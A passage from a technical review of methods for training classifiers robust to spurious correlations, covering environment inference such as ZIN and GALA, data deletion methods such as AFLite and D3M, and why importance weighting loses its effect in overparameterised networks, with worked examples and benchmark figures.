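- For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) at least C, where C is a positive constant.

The first condition means that Z adds nothing about the label beyond what the stable features provide. The second requires Z to reveal that every spurious feature is unstable. In the counterexample, suppose the first environment's data all came from one year and the second's from the next. Under process A, knowing the year leaves the uncertainty about the label given shape at 0.811 bits but lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Under process B, knowing the year lowers the uncertainty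 given shape from 0.811 to 0.802 bits and leaves the uncertainty given colour unchanged. The year therefore identifies the process, but the changes in uncertainty are small. The theorem's minimum for λ is inversely proportional to C and is at least 70 under process A.

The conditions are sufficient if the classifier is flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and adding other features cannot hide a spurious one. Lin and colleagues also prove, under similar assumptions, that both conditions are necessary. ZIN leaves out a stable feature if the first fails and includes a spurious one if the second fails. These proofs cover choosing among given features. They extend the sufficient conditions to linear mixtures of features in a separate result, but there is no guarantee for deep networks in general.

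Letting ρ depend on the label breaks the first condition. For example, ρ could put all examples with one label in the first environment and the rest in the second, and then no feature would look stable. Lin and colleagues point out that giving each example its own assignment, as EIIL does, allows such splits. EIIL therefore has no general guarantee, although it can still work, as it does on Colored MNIST, where it reaches 67.2%.

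In one simulation, each example had a location with two coordinates, and the spurious feature's strength varied only with the second. With the second coordinate as Z, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2%. With the first coordinate, which violates the second condition, it was 16.8%, about the same as ordinary training. With the inputs and labels as Z, it was 58.9%.

Choosing Z requires some knowledge of how the data arose. Lin and colleagues advise against any variable that is a direct cause or a direct effect of the label. In one test, they trained land-cover classifiers on satellite data from outside Africa and tested them on data from Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for ordinary training, 64.8% for EIIL, 62.5% for ZIN with climate variables and 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude. Climate probably did less well than latitude and longitude because it helps determine what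 grows in a place, and so carries information about the label.

On CelebA portraits with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, ZIN received other facial traits as Z. Its worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one trait, which was no better than ordinary training, to 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven traits is high cheekbones, which a smile makes more prominent, so it is arguably an effect of the label, which would break Lin and colleagues' rule. ZIN still improved with this trait included, so it may tolerate some violation of its conditions.

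### An assumption about which feature varies

Auxiliary variables are often unavailable for graphs, such as molecules represented by their atoms and bonds. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) try to do without them. In their setting, each graph contains one part with a stable relation to the label and another with a spurious relation to it.

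Some earlier methods create new environments by combining the estimated stable part of one graph with the estimated spurious part of another and keeping the first graph's label. Chen and colleagues show that these environments make the problem worse if the method confuses the two parts. Suppose the stable part agrees with the label in 75% of the original graphs and the spurious part in 85%. In the new graphs, the spurious part still agrees with the label in 85%, but the stable part agrees in only half.

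Inferring the original environments is no safer. Suppose the stable part agrees with the label in 80% of the graphs in each of two equally large environments, while the spurious part agrees in 90% of one and 70% of the other. Both then agree with the label in 80% of the pooled data, and nothing in that data distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. Every spurious part's relation to the label must change between at least two training environments, and the same part, stable or spurious, must be more strongly related to the label in every environment.

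The second assumption does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In process A, colour is stronger than shape in both environments, at 80% and 90% against 75%. In process B, colour is again stronger in both, at 85% against 80% and 70%. In each process, the strength of the spurious feature changes between environments and that of the stable feature does not. Both processes satisfy both assumptions, yet they produce the same pooled data. If Chen and colleagues' theorem is correct, its third condition must exclude one of the processes. That condition requires a division of the training graphs into two sets whose spurious parts share no information once the label is known, and one cannot tell from the data alone whether a division has this property.

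The GALA method trains an assistant model in the ordinary way, then separates the graphs the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. On artificial graphs with three classes, where the stable part had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious part 0.9, accuracy was 42.7% for ordinary training, 39.7% for EIIL and 72.5% for GALA. When the stable part was stronger, at 0.8 against 0.6, accuracy was 77.3% for ordinary training and 84.3% for GALA. On six datasets for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, GALA's gains over ordinary training were smaller, between 0.8 and 3.8 points. EIIL did worse than ordinary training on five of the six.

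### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling more examples at random from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the same joint distribution. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each image's recorded source, such as its hospital or region, to decide which images to label next. The source is much like Z in ZIN, a noisy clue to the environment.

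Active learning normally requests labels for the examples the current classifier is least certain about. This works poorly when the classifier relies on a shortcut such as the background, because it may be confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, and that image then goes unlabelled. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the classifier's uncertainty over all the unlabelled images from each source and request labels mainly from the source with the highest average.

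They tested this on a pool of 4,000 Colored MNIST images from four sources. One source, which supplied 10% of the images, reversed the relation between colour and label found in the others. Their method needed 106 labels to reach a worst-group accuracy of 70%, compared with 360 for sampling equally from all sources and 736 for choosing the most uncertain individual images. Random sampling did not reach 60%. On real tissue images from five hospitals, their method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, compared with 464 for equal sampling.

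The advantage shrank when each source contained a mixture of environments. The method also benefits from a source that reverses the shortcut, because labelling more of its images cancels the correlation. In Lin and colleagues' process A, colour agrees with the label for at least 80% of examples in both environments, so no choice of sources would make colour uninformative. One would have to compare the sources instead, as IRM does.

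### Methods from 2026

Newer methods for inferring environments still need an assumption. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. After a short period of ordinary training, it computes each class's average representation, called its prototype. An example's margin is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class. Examples with margins up to the median form one environment and the rest form the other. Training then continues with the IRM penalty and a second penalty on differences in average loss between the two environments.

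A median split cannot isolate bias-conflicting examples when they are rare. They are only 5% of the Waterbirds training images, so they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. Even at that maximum, the background would still predict the label for 90% of one environment and 100% of the other. This 10-point difference is about the same as the one between the recorded environments of Colored MNIST, and much smaller than the one EIIL looks for.

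ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, but the inferred environments contributed little to that result. After training, Wang and colleagues refit the last layer on validation images with group labels. They compared four variants of the training that precedes this refit, including one without the invariance penalties and one that took the environment split from a separate, frozen network. Worst-group accuracy across the variants ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it. The variant without the penalties then scored slightly higher than the one with them. An older method that refits the last layer in the same way, without inferring any environments, had already reached 92.9%.

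*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), follows ZIN in inferring unrecorded environments from auxiliary variables. Within each environment, a second network learns to weight difficult examples more heavily. The same weights apply to the prediction loss and the invariance penalty. If only the loss mattered, the ideal weight of an example would be proportional to exp(loss/β), where β limits how far the weights can concentrate on a few examples. With β = 1, an example with a loss of 2 would have 6.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

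Sharing the weights helped in simulations with known environments, where the spurious correlation reversed and the inputs became noisier at test time. In the hardest setting, worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when the weights applied only to the prediction loss. Wrong labels are a risk, as with other loss-based weights. On CelebA with 10% of the training labels corrupted, the learned weights gave corrupted examples about their proportionate share of the total weight, while two simpler rules that select the highest-loss examples gave them about twice that share.

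Wang and colleagues also tested whether the auxiliary variable mattered by shuffling it across examples. For house-price prediction, with year of construction as the auxiliary variable, shuffling raised the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.51, so the inferred environments were useful. On Adult, a set of census records labelled by income, shuffling barely changed accuracy. The inferred environments there carried almost no information even before shuffling (normalised mutual information was 0.007 out of a possible 1), so the good results on Adult must come from something else.

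## Deleting examples instead of weighting them

Most of the methods above keep every training example and change its weight. Deleting an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. If photographs of waterbirds on water have small weights, a network that trains for long enough can still learn the background from them. Deleting those photographs prevents this, but it also removes the information they contain about the stable feature, the birds' bills, feet and plumage.

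Deletion has to come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks for 70 passes over data in which some examples contained a spurious pattern, then for another 70 passes without those examples. On all three datasets, the networks still depended on the pattern about as much as before. Adjusting the trained networks using an estimate of the deleted examples' influence did no better.

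### Cutting every group to the size of the smallest

If the groups are known, one can keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so Idrissi and colleagues kept 224 of the 4,795, less than 5%. This discards 3,442 landbirds on land and 1,001 waterbirds on water. It also discards 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are bias-conflicting and therefore among the most useful images.

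Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for keeping all the images and sampling the groups equally. The difference is within the spread between runs, though one might have expected subsampling to do clearly worse, since equal sampling has an effective sample size of about 650. Subsampling also needs less tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 1.5 points with subsampling and by 12 with equal sampling, because weights can lose their effect once a network fits every example.

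Deleting images to balance only the classes works badly. On Waterbirds, it leaves 1,113 landbirds, about 56 of them on water, so the background still predicts the label for 95% of the remaining images. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains how a classifier can improve with less data. It studies the linear classifier with the largest margin, which unregularised training approaches when a linear boundary can separate the classes. With a single feature, the boundary lies midway between the two closest examples from opposite classes, so it depends only on these extreme examples.

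Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and its mean is −4 in the majority class, which has 10,000 examples, and 4 in the minority class, which has 100. The most extreme majority example is typically about 3.85 from its mean, and the most extreme minority example about 2.51. The boundary, halfway between these two examples, is therefore at about 0.67, which is too close to the minority, and it misclassifies 0.043% of minority examples. Deleting all but 100 majority examples moves the boundary to zero on average, where it would misclassify only 0.003%. If the feature were uniformly distributed instead, deletion would make almost no difference, because the most extreme of 10,000 examples would be barely further from the mean than the most extreme of 100. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes.

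### AFLite: deleting whatever is easy to predict

Without group labels, one has to decide which examples to delete in some other way. AFLite deletes those that simple classifiers predict most reliably. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. On SNLI, the inference dataset based on image captions, it works as follows:

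1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, use it to turn every other example into a fixed list of features, and discard that tenth.
2. Split the remaining examples at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on 50,000 of them and predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75, and return to step 2. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples qualify or the data reach a chosen size.

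AFLite rescores the remaining examples after each round of deletion, which keeps it from reversing the shortcut. Suppose there are 900 aligned and 100 conflicting examples, and the features record only the background. Every aligned example scores 1 at first. Deleting them all at once would leave only conflicting examples, where the background predicts the opposite label. If AFLite instead deletes 100 at a time, the background stops being informative once 100 aligned examples are left, so scores fall to about 0.5 and the deletion stops.

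Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to filter both the training and the test data of SNLI, which left 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa trained on 92,000 random pairs still reached 88.3% on the original test data. The accuracy of a version given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so AFLite had removed much of a known shortcut without anyone specifying it.

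They trained models on larger filtered sets to test whether filtering helps on data from other sources. The HANS figures below cover only the non-entailed pairs. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that are hard for image classifiers to label correctly.

| Test | All training data | Random subset | AFLite subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
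| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 20.6% | 8.5% | 10.4% |

The gains on HANS are large, but accuracy on the entailed half may have fallen, as it did with Clark and colleagues' weights. Among other language tests, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1% on the first round of Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs written to fool classifiers, but fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom.

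On ImageNet-A, classifiers trained on filtered data were more accurate than those trained after random deletion, but only half as accurate as those trained on all the data. Le Bras and colleagues point out that RoBERTa had already learned a good deal about language before training on inference data, while their image classifiers had no comparable pretraining.

The main objection to AFLite is that an example can be predictable because it is easy. In one deleted pair, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." People can recognize this as an entailment without relying on a shortcut. In one pair that AFLite kept, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis describes a man giving a speech. That pair is labeled "neutral", which many readers would dispute. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on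 the original data to 77.8% on the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete genuinely easy examples.

A different threshold would not solve this, because the features come from a network trained on the task itself, and a high score can reflect either a spurious correlation or meaningful signal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes the same dilemma for balancing in general, where too little leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

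### D3M: deleting the examples that harm the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, instead estimate how each training example affects the groups on which the classifier does badly. They rely on a datamodel, a formula that predicts the result of training on any subset D of the data. For a validation example z, it approximates the classifier's confidence in the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), by a sum:

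f(z) ≈ Σ_(i in D) τ_i(z)

Each coefficient τ_i(z) is the estimated effect of including training example i. Measuring these effects directly would require retraining the classifier many thousands of times, so Jain and colleagues use an existing estimator, TRAK. It compares the gradients of the training and validation examples and adjusts for similarity among the training gradients. They average the estimates over 100 networks, each trained on half the data.

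Averaging the coefficients over the validation examples in group g gives τ_i(g), the effect of training example i on that group. The example's alignment score is then

A_i = Σ_g exp(loss_g) τ_i(g) / Σ_g exp(loss_g)

so groups with a higher loss count for more. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 2.0 and 0.1, which get 87% and 13% of the weight. A training example that lowers the first group's confidence by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.3 has a score of −0.048. D3M deletes every example with a negative score and trains a new classifier on the rest.

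Only the validation examples need group labels. A variant called Auto-D3M needs none, because it divides each class according to which training examples the predictions depend on. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues chose the division by inspection. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
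| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Group subsampling | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

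The Waterbirds comparison is weak evidence for D3M because Just Train Twice and Group DRO did far worse in it than in their original tests, which used a larger network.

The age task shows the advantage of choosing deletions carefully. Its training set has 40,000 portraits of old men and young women and 10,000 of young men and old women, so balancing the groups by subsampling means deleting 30,000. D3M deleted between 10,000 and 12,500 (the paper implies both figures) and did seven points better than subsampling. Gender must still have predicted age for about three quarters of the remaining portraits, so D3M improved the worst group without making age and gender independent.

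Part of the gain seems to come from removing wrong labels. The lowest-scoring portraits included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many were mislabelled. Deleting every portrait in the five worst categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Removing wrong labels is an advantage over methods that up-weight a first model's errors. But some young people do have grey hair, and deleting their portraits makes hair colour a more reliable clue to age in the training data. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this new shortcut, because gender defines the groups.

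### Why standard difficulty scores pick the wrong examples

Researchers also select subsets, often called coresets, to reduce the computation needed for training, and they usually rank examples by difficulty. A common measure, EL2N from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities early in training and a prediction that gives the true label a probability of 1. When data are plentiful, the usual advice is to keep the difficult examples.

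Suppose the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.2 for an ordinary mallard on land and, because of the background, 0.9 for an unusual waterbird on water. Their EL2N scores are 1.13 and 0.14, so EL2N ranks the ordinary bird as more difficult.

This happens early in training under Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning the shortcut first, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, with β_s and β_c for the strengths of the spurious and stable features and α for the share of aligned examples. At the start, the network's outputs average zero, so all examples pull on it equally hard. They all agree about the bird, whose contribution to the correct answer grows at a rate of β_c/2. Aligned and conflicting examples pull the background's contribution in opposite directions. Only the difference between their shares, α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, has an effect. The network's margin in favour of the true label therefore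 changes at these rates:

aligned: [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] / 2

conflicting: [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] / 2

With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, the rates are 1.4 and −0.4. The loss on aligned examples falls while the loss on conflicting ones rises, so any score based on the loss separates the two backgrounds.

The theorem assumes that separate parts of the network process the bird and the background, and its simplest version also assumes that all birds are equally easy to recognize. In a more general version, feature strengths vary by image, and the loss on an image with the wrong background can still fall if the bird is distinctive enough.

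The effect of deleting examples depends on the dataset and on which examples remain. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares five ways to score examples and five rules for selecting them on ten datasets. It finds that models trained on different subsets can have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

### Separate scores for the bird and the background

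Fazla and Hashemi's remedy, the two-stage cumulative sample loss, gives each image two scores. To score the background, they train a bias model for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, they set every image's weight to

λ_i = exp(−loss_i / median loss)

An image's background score is its average loss over this training. An image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median gets 0.007, so the weighting should favour images with the usual background.

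The bird score is a second network's average loss on an image, computed without the bias model. This second network is trained with the product of experts while the bias model is frozen.

The method first clusters the images by how the bias model's loss on them changed during training. Images in the high-loss cluster should be mostly bias-conflicting, so the method keeps as many of them as the subset can hold. It fills the remaining places from the other cluster using the bird score. It picks birds of every difficulty for small subsets but the easiest birds for larger ones, because aligned images with difficult birds are the most likely to make the network rely on the background.

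The table gives worst-group accuracy after keeping a tenth of each dataset. MetaShift has images of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and UrbanCars has images of city and country cars on city or country backgrounds.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, classes weighted equally | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
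| Lowest EL2N scores | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Two-score selection | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Conflicting images first, the rest random (needs group labels) | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |

Keeping only the images with the highest EL2N scores worked well on Waterbirds, where conflicting images are rare, but poorly on MetaShift. MetaShift has 300 conflicting images, and a tenth of the dataset is 180 images, so a subset of that size made up of the hardest images could easily be mostly conflicting ones, which would reverse the correlation.

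On Waterbirds, two-score selection raised worst-group accuracy by 10.76 points according to the tables (the text also gives 11.33 and 10.44), while average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. A tenth of Waterbirds happens to be an especially favourable size because it is about 480 images, twice the number of conflicting ones. If the method selected all 240 conflicting images and 240 typical aligned ones, each background would have about 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so label and background would be independent. Larger subsets must include more aligned images, and worst-group accuracy fell to 88.6% when Fazla and Hashemi kept 40% of the data and to 83.7% when they kept 80%.

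The bird score contributed little on Waterbirds. Using group labels to find the conflicting images and then choosing the aligned ones at random gave 92.7%, while Fazla and Hashemi got 92.1% when they combined the same group labels with the bird score. On Colored MNIST, the bird score helped, giving 88.3% compared with 71.7% for random choice.

The method reduces the amount of training data but not the computing time. Computing the scores takes about 10% longer than an ordinary training run, and the final classifier then trains for as many updates as it would on the full dataset. But the selected images can be reused to train other networks. On Waterbirds, subsets chosen with one network raised the worst-group accuracy of three others by 8 to 16 points.

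### When deletion beats weighting

Deletion tends to do better than weighting when the shortcut covers most of the data, the network is already pretrained, and training continues until it fits every example. It does worse when the network still has much to learn from the examples that deletion would remove.

There are theoretical reasons to think that extra majority examples sometimes have little value. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) considers unequal classes and assumes little about the shape of their distributions. For some problems of this kind, every method's error exceeds the best possible by at least

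1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and adding majority examples does not lower it at all. Undersampling achieves the best possible rate in this setting. But the bound describes the hardest problems, and in easier ones the majority can teach a classifier a good deal about the minority.

MultiNLI is probably such a case. Only 7% of its training pairs have a negation in the hypothesis, so a classifier must learn much more than that shortcut to do well. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves about 4% of the pairs. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% and equal sampling 69.6%, while Group DRO reached 78.0%. They suggest that complete balancing is too harsh for such a mild correlation. D3M deletes only examples that seem to do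 harm, and its 76.0% on the same task fits this explanation.

Losing data can also hurt classifiers of medical images. In *When More is Less* (2023), classifiers trained on data from two hospitals could use signs of the hospital to predict a disease that was more common in one of them. Deleting examples until the disease was equally common in both often, but not always, improved worst-group accuracy. Balancing helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size, so some of the failures probably came from having fewer examples.

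## When correct weights make no difference: networks that fit every example

Many of the failures so far came from giving weight to the wrong examples, but even exactly right weights can fail. A large network is usually overparameterised, meaning it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. If training continues long enough after it fits them all, the network may end up as nearly the same classifier whatever the weights were.

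*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) contrasts networks that fit every example with a simpler model. A straight line fitted to points on a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that fits every point has no such errors, so weights can affect it only by changing the course of training.

### Why the weights wear off

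The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the classifier's score in favour of the true label. This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising the scores even after the classifier gets every example right. Once m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's score by log 19, or 2.9. That reduction is large when scores are around 3 but negligible when they are around 300.

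Suppose two numbers describe each image, one for the bird and one for the background, and each is positive when it points to the true label. Nineteen aligned images show an ordinary bird on its usual background, (1, 2). One conflicting image shows an unusually distinctive bird on the wrong background, (4, −2). A linear classifier multiplies the first number by θ₁ and the second by θ₂ and adds the results. It classifies an ordinary bird on the wrong background, (1, −2), correctly only if θ₂/θ₁ is below 0.5. The table shows this ratio during gradient descent starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.01. A weight of 19 on the conflicting image gives it the same total weight as the aligned images.

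| Training steps | θ₂/θ₁, equal weights | θ₂/θ₁, conflicting image weighted by 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both classifiers label all 20 training images correctly in every row. After 100 steps, the weighted classifier would also correctly label the ordinary bird on the wrong background, but by 1,000 steps it would not.

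The limit is the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the closest training example. With a ratio of 0.75, both kinds of image are 2 units from the boundary. If the classifier ignored the background, the aligned images would be only 1 unit away. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument that weights cannot change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 19 is the same as including it 19 times, and extra copies don't change which example is closest. They credit Xu, Ye and Ruan (2020) with proving this for any positive weights when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

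### How quickly the effect fades

In the linear example, the weights still matter after a million steps. Byrd and Lipton measured how long they matter in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect by the end. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is loose because the first figure uses majority votes over nine runs.

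Since the classes were balanced, the weights had no imbalance to correct in this experiment. In another, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and lowered the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate. The removal clearly changed the network's predictions, and the weights did not reverse the change. Flipping 5% of the training labels made no difference either, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

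The effect of the weights can outlast normal training, however. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. This may be why Clark and colleagues' weights still had a large effect on BERT's accuracy on HANS.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, probably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, does not limit the scores and did not preserve the effect. The weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, after 1,000 passes. Without batch normalisation, the network behaved like the plain convolutional network, and Byrd and Lipton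 could not fully explain why. They also object that, with L2 regularisation, a weight's effect depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, while Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted groups in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They weighted each group in CelebA and Waterbirds by one over its size and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most 57.6% in models that fitted every training example.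 Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

The large models classified every rare training image correctly but did worst on new images from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, because the model fits each rare image using details peculiar to it. They argue that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorising. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background must memorise the 240 conflicting images, while one that relies on the bird must memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. If that is a tenth of the training set, or about 480 images, relying on the background requires less memorising.

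Their theorem makes this precise for a linear model with many noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. The squared length of the parameter vector grows with the total number of examples if a solution uses only the stable feature, but can grow with just the number of minority examples if it uses only the spurious one. The largest-margin solution is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1, so it relies on the spurious feature when the minority is small. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the stable one, the large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a small weighted model can keep that error below a quarter.

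Such a tiny minority is rare in practice, but simulations with a 10% minority showed the same pattern. The best small model reached 71.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 45% for very large ones. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better than small ones. This also suggests why deleting aligned examples can work where weights fail, since it leaves fewer difficult birds to memorise.

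### A theorem for weights that change during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that changing the weights during training, as Group DRO does, is not enough to avoid the problem shown for fixed weights. Their results cover methods that minimise a weighted sum of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step.

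The simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. With the squared loss, each step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ_i q_i(t) (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i

where q_i(t) is the current weight of example i and η is the learning rate. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs x_i to the parameters. The weights change the multiples but cannot add any other direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting parameters, fits all the labels. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with five images of a 0 and one of a 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

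The proof that the training error reaches zero requires a small learning rate and weights that each settle at a positive value, so the theorem does not apply to deleting examples. For fully connected networks trained with the squared loss, the difference between weighted and ordinary training shrinks to zero as the layers become wider. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, both converge to the largest-margin boundary. The proof does not extend to unregularised networks with the logistic loss, because their parameters grow without limit and a linear model no longer approximates them.

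Weak regularisation does not change the conclusion. If a very wide regularised network still gets its squared-error training loss below ε, its predictions differ by at most about √ε from those of a network given ordinary training without regularisation. In the experiment with six digits, a small L2 penalty left the three solutions identical. A penalty 100 times as strong made them differ, but the models no longer fitted the training data.

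### A loss that preserves the weights

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential shape of the logistic loss. They replace it, for scores of at least 1, with

loss(m) = 1 / m^α

and use a rescaled logistic loss below that. With α = 1, a weight of w turns 1/m into 1/(m/w). It divides the score by w instead of subtracting log w, so its effect doesn't fade as the scores grow. For linear classifiers they prove that training approaches the direction that minimises

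Σ_i w_i / (θ · z_i)^α

where θ has length 1 and z_i is the input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. In the example with 20 images, θ₂/θ₁ now approaches 1.07 with equal weights and 0.47 with a weight of 19. The weighted classifier would therefore continue to get the ordinary bird on the wrong background right. Squaring the weight to 361 would bring the ratio to −0.02, so the classifier would almost ignore the background.

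Weights larger than the usual ones also help in Wang and colleagues' theory. They study two classes in a high-dimensional space. One class is τ times as common as the other in training, but the two are equally common in the test. With α = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class, the test error goes to zero as the data grow, provided the class centres are far enough apart. The largest-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth when the imbalance is severe. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the opposite, traditional approach of raising weights to a power between 0 and 1 to make training more stable. Cubing the weights does not work in general. In the bird example, it would give a ratio of −0.30 and make the classifier count the usual background as evidence against the true label.

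Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on 2% of CelebA, which left only 33 images in the smallest group, and on CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs. The test sets were balanced. To get the larger weights, they squared the usual weights for CelebA and raised them to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial |
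|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Usual weights | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Larger weights | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Usual weights, stopped early | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Larger weights, stopped early | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

In the first three rows, the networks fit every training example, and weights improved accuracy only with the polynomial loss, by up to 4.2 points on CelebA and 6.6 on cats and dogs. Part of this gain makes up for the polynomial loss's lower accuracy without weights.

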